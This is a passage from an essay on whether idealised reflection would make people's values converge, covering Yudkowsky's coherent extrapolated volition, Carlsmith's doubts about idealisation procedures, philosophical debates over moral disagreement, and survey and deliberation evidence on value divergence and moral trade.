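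Fred's wish not to murder Steve, which emerges only when Yudkowsky imagines Fred with less hatred, is at medium distance.

Yudkowsky stated the proposal itself in what he called poetic terms. The AI should carry out what people would wish under four conditions:

- They *knew more*, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
- They *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better.
- They *were more the people we wished we were*. Yudkowsky distinguished "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what we wish we were.
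- They *had grown up farther together*. People develop by dealing with one another, so the AI should not extrapolate each of them as if they lived alone in a padded cell.

Four further clauses govern how the AI uses the results. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and leave options open where they depend on decisions humanity has not yet made. It should also act where those wishes support one another instead of interfering. It should leave out any desire that people would not want counted, and it should be able to rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

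As Yudkowsky later explained, "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts of people's idealised wishes that fit together. This is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If we could express strength as a number, ten people with a strength of 7 would outweigh 60 people with a strength of 1, by 70 to 60.

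Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when extrapolating far from people's present wishes. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our incomprehensible future selves would value cheesecake enormously. He thought this might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

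This is a sensible answer to the problem of alien advisers, because it limits their authority without ignoring them. Yudkowsky was even stricter about people overriding each other's wishes. If a friend has told Jon everything about the camps and Jon still wants to stay, the friend should not send him away for the sake of his volition, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for other people's own good.

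### What changed after 2001

By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer removed the personality layer before extrapolating. He included beliefs, ideas picked up from other people and the pressures of social life, and excluded only what people would themselves want to leave out.

He also moved the search for agreement from the beginning of the process to the end. Suppose Jon and Maria both have a taste for revenge that they would disown after reflection. Superposing their dispositions would reinforce that taste, while coherent extrapolated volition would drop it. If they started with different values but reached the same conclusion after reflection, that conclusion would count, even though no shared disposition led to it. So the method no longer requires finding a panhuman component. The programmers still choose the procedure, and that choice affects everyone.

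That choice can be decisive. One way to combine people's idealised wishes is to let them negotiate, with a randomly chosen person becoming dictator if they fail to agree. Arbital includes a warning about this, which Yudkowsky added in 2023 and credited to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that an ordinary dictator would create a future worth 1 to everyone else, and that 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for others, worth −100. The expected value of failing to agree is then

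0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future, worth 0, would be better than that. The 1 per cent could therefore demand nearly all the world's resources in exchange for not tormenting anybody. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the rule.

### Who chooses the procedure?

According to Arbital, even terms such as "know more" seem to be value-laden. Carlsmith's essay centres on this point. He had been inclined to accept what he calls idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would favour it after some idealisation process. The word "because" excludes theories in which better-informed people merely get better at noticing an independent truth.

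He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its design. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and check the slot to see whether its values had survived. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs that idealisation is supposed to make coherent. On this view, a person's values are whatever the idealisation procedure produces, so we can't judge the procedure by whether it preserves them.

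The difficulty is easy to miss in ordinary examples. Carlsmith gives eight cases in which idealisation seems to correct a mistake, but only one is plainly a mistake of fact, in which Alfred devotes himself to the happiness of a puppy that is really an unfeeling robot. In another, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a piano, but would give the money to prevent malaria if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Many people will feel that Denny would then see more clearly, but he could also imagine the piano more vividly, and the facts alone don't determine which picture should move him more. In a third case, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Idealisers usually side with the second desire, although Harriet has both.

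It can also be hard to distinguish learning from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist who learns about the novel has to decide whether their ideal self would have read it, though what looks like a trap now will seem like a revelation once they have read it. The order of experiences may matter too. A month in a refugee camp might commit Jon to relief work for life, and a month looking after a friend's baby might do the opposite. If Jon needs both experiences to be fully informed, their order may determine what he ends up wanting, and ten such experiences have 3,628,800 possible orders.

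Carlsmith considers three ways to single out one procedure as the right one, and finds problems with all of them.

The first option is to rely on the facts alone. Full information is the strongest candidate, since someone who has it lacks no facts. But if the facts don't determine how much usefulness to strangers matters compared with closeness to his family, Jon can't settle the question by learning all of them. Philosophers often say that he should then balance his principles against his judgements about particular cases, but someone still has to decide how much weight a simple principle deserves against a strong intuition. Simplicity is useful in physics because simple theories have often turned out to be true, but that reason doesn't apply where there is no independent truth to find.

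The second is to use the procedure the person endorses, as Yudkowsky partly did by referring to the people we wish we were. But Jon may be as divided about the procedure as he is about the two lives. On some days he trusts long, calm reflection, and on others he thinks people who reflect too long talk themselves out of what they love. He could also be mistaken about the procedure. If he most admired people who never question their upbringing, his preferred method would leave his false belief about relief organisations uncorrected.

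The third option is to use the procedure Jon would endorse if he were idealised, but this is circular, because we would already need an idealisation procedure to find out which one he would endorse. Choosing a procedure that Jon would endorse after going through it doesn't help, since a competent brainwasher can make victims grateful for the brainwashing. Any stopping point also seems arbitrary. If ten copies of Jon think for a thousand years and check one another's reasoning, we can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies thinking for a billion years.

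Reasonable ways of working out what someone prefers can give different answers, even in simple cases. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. To help them, we could make them choose from all three at once, measure which one they enjoy most, or point out that their preferences are circular and ask again. Each method could lead to a different topping. With pizza we can just let them choose, but if Jon's preferences between whole lives depend on the method in this way, there may be no fact about which life he values more.

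### When the procedures disagree

Carlsmith allows that much of this may not matter. Some people are bald even though the word "bald" has no exact boundary. Perhaps most sensible procedures give similar results, and even if they don't, they may rule out the same things. Hardly any plausible ideal version of Carlsmith would devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. This is a good reply, and it fits Yudkowsky's preference for letting extrapolated wishes prevent things more easily than they bring them about. Nearly every procedure would also rule out Jon staying at home *because* he believes relief organisations waste their money, if in fact they don't. But half the procedures could still favour one of the two lives and half the other.

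Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, rather than only discovering them. He treats idealised selves as advisers whom he may trust more or less, and he often trusts a modest one more than a galactic one. One of his favourites is a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect people, but is no cleverer than he is. A friend worried that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow it.

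This avoids the circle, but it loses some of the appeal of idealisation, which explained how someone could be wrong about what they value. If Jon can overrule every ideal version of himself, it is harder to say what would make his choice a mistake. Carlsmith thinks such choices need not be arbitrary, but says he has not worked out why.

A common argument for deferring to ideal reflection is that if different procedures converge, people who ignore them miss something important, and if they don't, people lose nothing by following one of them. One reader replied that this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled. For example, Jon hardly knows what he wants, so he risks little by reflecting for a long time. But Maria is sure that she should give away a third of her income, and if a procedure led her to change her mind, she could lose something she now thinks worth defending.

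## Would people agree after ideal reflection?

Idealisation might improve everyone's values without making them the same. If Jon and Maria reflect for years, and he chooses to coach football while she chooses to work in refugee camps, the difference isn't a problem. But Yudkowsky's later proposal works only as far as people's idealised wishes fit together, and many philosophers think moral questions have answers only if people would converge on them.

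The argument for convergence assumes that nearly everyone has the same basic moral machinery. People still reach different verdicts, partly because some have false beliefs or reason badly. Ideal conditions would remove both faults, so the values that remain should be the same in everyone.

This argument is incomplete because mechanisms of the same design can have different settings. Its defenders also need to claim that reflection would make the settings converge, or that the remaining differences would not affect people's conclusions.

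### How much moral disagreement is error?

Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* responds to an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. In the post's example, Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Chappell had objected that if Bob uses "wrong" to mean "forbidden by Bob's morality", then Bob is only reporting what his morality forbids, and Sally has nothing to dispute.

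Yudkowsky replied that Bob can be mistaken about his own morality, because his morality is more like a procedure than a list of verdicts, and he has never worked through all its results. Bob might wrongly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He might have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing might still sway him even though he no longer thinks it should. Or he might believe that the Bible settles moral questions, which Yudkowsky considered a mistake about what morality is.

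On this account, when Sally contradicts Bob, she is predicting that most people would agree with her if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments, and Bob is predicting the opposite. If their moralities differ too deeply for any argument to settle their disagreement, both are mistaken in thinking they mean the same thing by "wrong". Yudkowsky advised against concluding this about another human being. He thought even a psychopath has enough in common with other people to share their meaning, if the psychopath would choose to be cured once fully informed.

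Readers were less sure. One, who avoided steak because cows might feel pain and fear death, asked whether brain research could ever get people to agree about eating it. Another replied that he accepted those facts but still thought eating steak was a good idea. A third asked what evidence Yudkowsky had that most moral disagreements come from missing information or faulty reasoning. The post offers none. It explains how Bob could be wrong but doesn't show that most people like him are.

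### Must rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the stronger claim that something is desirable only if everyone would want it once their beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism. "Everyone" included every possible being, not just living people. If living people all happened to want only pleasure, beings who all wanted something else would have a different morality, and Smith thought morality could not depend on such an accident. He expected moral argument to produce agreement, because people who change their minds about what is desirable tend to change what they want.

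Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls this line of argument a dead end. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and find reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To say which of them went wrong, we would need to know whose premises deserved belief. The obvious test, whether the premises lead to the moral truth, would be circular, because Smith was relying on convergence to establish that there is a moral truth.

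Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) disputes the idea that rational agents must converge on the same values. Street described "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are bizarre but who have no false beliefs and never contradict themselves. One is a Caligula who wants above all to torture others. Another, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Street argued that such people need not be making any mistake.

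How plausible this is depends on the details. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he will spend Tuesday regretting his choice. As Chappell noted in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), his earlier and later selves then conflict, which makes him a poor example of coherence. The Caligula's preferences do not conflict in this way.

Coherent extrapolated volition needs agreement only among the people it covers, and that agreement could be an accident of evolution. One imaginary person with strange but consistent values can refute a claim about every possible being, but not a claim about humans. Nobody seems to be indifferent to what happens to them on future Tuesdays, and if people share moral machinery, such eccentrics should be rare.

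Smith now tries to derive universal obligations from the nature of agency. He thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without deciding whether parasites are a good thing. He also thinks the best account of an ideal agent will include moral requirements. Even if Smith is right, Caligula could accept that an ideal agent would be kinder than he is and still ask why he should want to be one.

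### Insults in the American South

Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed a real example, drawn from research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the culture of honour among white people in the American South. That culture permits a violent response to an insult. Nisbett and Cohen traced it to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where a man known to retaliate was less likely to have his animals stolen.

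Nisbett and Cohen's *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* describes an experiment in which employers across the United States received letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, in some letters he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to fight. In others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers, but the two groups did not differ in their sympathy for the thief.

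Doris and his co-authors consider three ways the difference could be due to a mistake. Self-interest is an unlikely cause, since the employers had nothing to gain from excusing a stranger. People in the two regions also don't seem to disagree about the facts, because everyone can see that the man was insulted. And there is no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners.

Fraser and Hauser objected that the two groups may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of such violence, which they did not count as a real moral disagreement. This fits the idea of shared machinery with different settings, but it doesn't show that people's judgments would converge, since two people who both disapprove of killing and sympathise with an insulted man can still disagree about whether to hire him.

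An older example comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi of the American Southwest in the 1950s. Doris and Stich write that Hopi children tied a string to a captured bird and played with it so roughly that it usually died, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain this attitude and found none. The Hopi did not think that birds were unable to feel pain, or that animals were rewarded for suffering in an afterlife. If anything, they saw animals as closer to humans than white Americans did.

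Both examples make it harder to blame all disagreement on ignorance. But nobody helped the employers or the Hopi to examine their views systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that the southern evidence is not enough to say confidently that the difference would survive such reflection. Southerners who thought hard about how many men die over insults might change their minds, or they might decide that honour is worth those deaths.

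### Equal information, different weights

A simple model shows how people can share a mechanism and all the relevant facts and still disagree. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its private schools. Maria and Jon both judge the plan by

value = liberty weight × change in liberty + equality weight × change in equality

Maria gives liberty a weight of 0.4 and equality 0.6, and Jon does the reverse. Both think that closing the schools would reduce liberty by 4 points. Maria expects equality to rise by 8 points, so closing them is worth −1.6 + 4.8 = 3.2 to her. Jon expects it to rise by only 2, so closing them is worth −2.4 + 0.8 = −1.6 to him.

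Then both learn that the true gain is 5. The plan is now worth 1.4 to Maria and −0.4 to Jon. Better information has reduced the gap between them from 4.8 to 1.8, but she still supports the plan and he still opposes it. Both would have supported it if the true gain had been above 6, and both would have opposed it if the gain had been below about 2.7. Correcting the facts therefore settles many disputes between people with different weights, but not the close ones.

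Questions of "how much" are harder to settle than questions of "whether". Suppose a town has a budget to divide between protecting liberty and promoting equality, and each doubling of spending on a goal advances it by the same amount. Maria would ideally spend 60 per cent on equality, and Jon 40 per cent. Learning more about the budget will not make their ideals match.

Someone who expects Maria and Jon to converge has to explain what would change their weights. If there is a moral truth about how liberty compares with equality, and careful thinkers can detect it, they might both move towards it. If there is no such truth, Maria could finish at 0.6 and Jon at 0.4 without either having made a mistake.

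### Why agreement about health and wealth proves little

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this agreement is weak evidence of what people would agree on after reflection.

Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want a cure for malaria. But once everyone is healthy and rich, the first may want people to live in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would regard as a disaster. This resembles the way moral theories diverge when a trait becomes extreme, except that here the conflict appears because resources are plentiful.

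Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The US government had been pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy when, in 1890, the church's president announced a revelation and the church gave up the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. If each step of reflection went in a random direction, the typical distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as much reflection would leave them about ten times as far apart. If good arguments led everyone towards the same place, the distance would level off or shrink. People's present closeness is therefore a poor guide to whether they would agree after much more reflection,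 though this doesn't prove that they would diverge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would push people strongly enough toward agreement. If moral facts are independent of what anyone wants, careful thinkers may well discover them, but the truth may seem so strange that people won't act on it. If there are no such facts, people would have to make too many choices to be likely to agree on them all. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. AI advisers could correct everyone's factual and logical mistakes without settling these questions.

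The argument is convincing if convergence requires people to agree on the best possible future, because a small difference in weights can then lead to very different choices. It is much weaker against partial convergence, because Maria and Jon could both conclude that factory farming is wrong and still disagree about how to use a galaxy.

### Have values been converging?

No study has observed people reflecting under ideal conditions. Researchers can observe only some of those conditions, such as more contact between cultures, better information, discussion with opponents, or long practice in moral reasoning.

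Contact between countries has increased greatly since the 1980s. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether national values grew more alike over that period, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They measured how widely countries' average answers were spread on 40 questions that appeared in every wave of the World Values Survey. The spread increased for 27 of them. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia, and 42 per cent for whether obedience is important in children.

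In the first surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike. Jackson and Medvedev also found that the countries most different from the rest of the world tended to be rich, especially in Europe.

The divergence may not last. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the distance between them did not change reliably between the 2000s and the 2010s. Some of the divergence could also come from countries moving in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020 and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half although both populations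 became more accepting. If Hong Kong is only slower, the gap will eventually close. Different speeds can't explain the difference over obedience, where Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions.

Greater contact and wealth evidently do not bring values together by themselves. But this is weak evidence about whether reflection would, because people can learn a great deal about foreigners without examining their own views, and governments also promote national traditions.

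Even a long trend towards agreement would need explaining. The spread of liberal values over the past two centuries might reflect better moral reasoning, but it might also reflect who won the major wars or what suits an industrial economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much moral progress came about because mistreated people protested, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

### What happens when people discuss and study moral questions?

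In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long-weekend event called America in One Room. Participants read balanced briefings on five issues, discussed the issues in mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

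Discussion can also widen disagreement between groups. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. Each group's members came either all from liberal Boulder or all from conservative Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative.

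The two experiments differed in who took part and what information they received, and an idealisation procedure would have to specify both. Neither experiment could show whether people had changed how much weight they give to different values. Someone who stops supporting a policy after learning what it costs may still value the same things just as much as before.

Philosophical argument can change moral opinions too, but a good argument can increase disagreement for a while before reducing it. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group and 29 per cent of the charity group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical. The chance that two randomly chosen students would disagree was therefore about 49 per cent in the meat group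 and 41 per cent in the charity group. If further argument persuaded 90 per cent of students, that chance would fall to 18 per cent.

### Do experts agree?

Moral philosophers have spent years examining arguments, so their views might give some idea of where reflection leads. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers sent 100 questions to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 responded. Of those who answered the question on ethical theories, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology (which puts duties and rights first) and 31 per cent consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Respondents could choose more than one theory.

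They agreed much more on some practical questions. About 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible, and 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Boespflug (2025) as evidence that several debates in applied ethics have clear majority positions. People can therefore agree about a case without agreeing on a theory, and this partial convergence is compatible with MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument.

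This agreement may have causes other than reflection. Academic philosophers tend to have similar educations and politics, and people who already hold certain views may be more likely to become philosophers. Their disagreement about theories could still be resolved. Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because people had pursued moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time.

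Expertise doesn't bring philosophers close to ideal conditions either. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas, including trolley problems, to 324 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics, and varied the order of the cases. Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and it changed which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study in 2015, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or among those who had to pause and think before answering.

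If two philosophers disagree only because they read the same cases in a different order, better conditions might remove the disagreement. But such order effects also make it harder to treat professional philosophy as an approximation of ideal reflection, and they give some support to Carlsmith's worry that the order of experiences could determine what an idealised person ends up valuing.

### Bargaining without agreement

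People whose moral views never converge may still get most of what they want. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, he can agree to recycle if she stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this moral trade and think it could achieve a great deal in a very rich future.

They imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar society and another that wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The two groups own equal shares of each of 100 galaxies. The first group gets 95 per cent of its possible value from the Milky Way, while the second values all the galaxies equally. If each group uses its own half of every galaxy, each achieves 50 per cent of its possible value. If the first group instead takes the whole Milky Way and the second takes everything else, the first achieves 95 per cent and the second 99 per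 cent.

Trade works less well when both groups always want more and each wants something the other finds worthless. If each group values all 100 galaxies equally, neither gains by swapping them, and each stays at 50 per cent. They can do better only if the same resources can serve both aims, as in a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Similar values can even make a bargain harder. Two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

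Bargaining also lets people make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he may wish that she had never been able to bargain with him. A similar threat led Yudkowsky to reject one rule for combining people's wishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that preventing such threats is worth a considerable sacrifice.

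Moral trade also requires that people with different values have something to trade. If a few people control nearly everything, a moral view that none of them holds will have little influence, no matter how many others would accept it after reflection. Animals own nothing, so they can benefit from a bargain only if someone else is willing to give something up for them.
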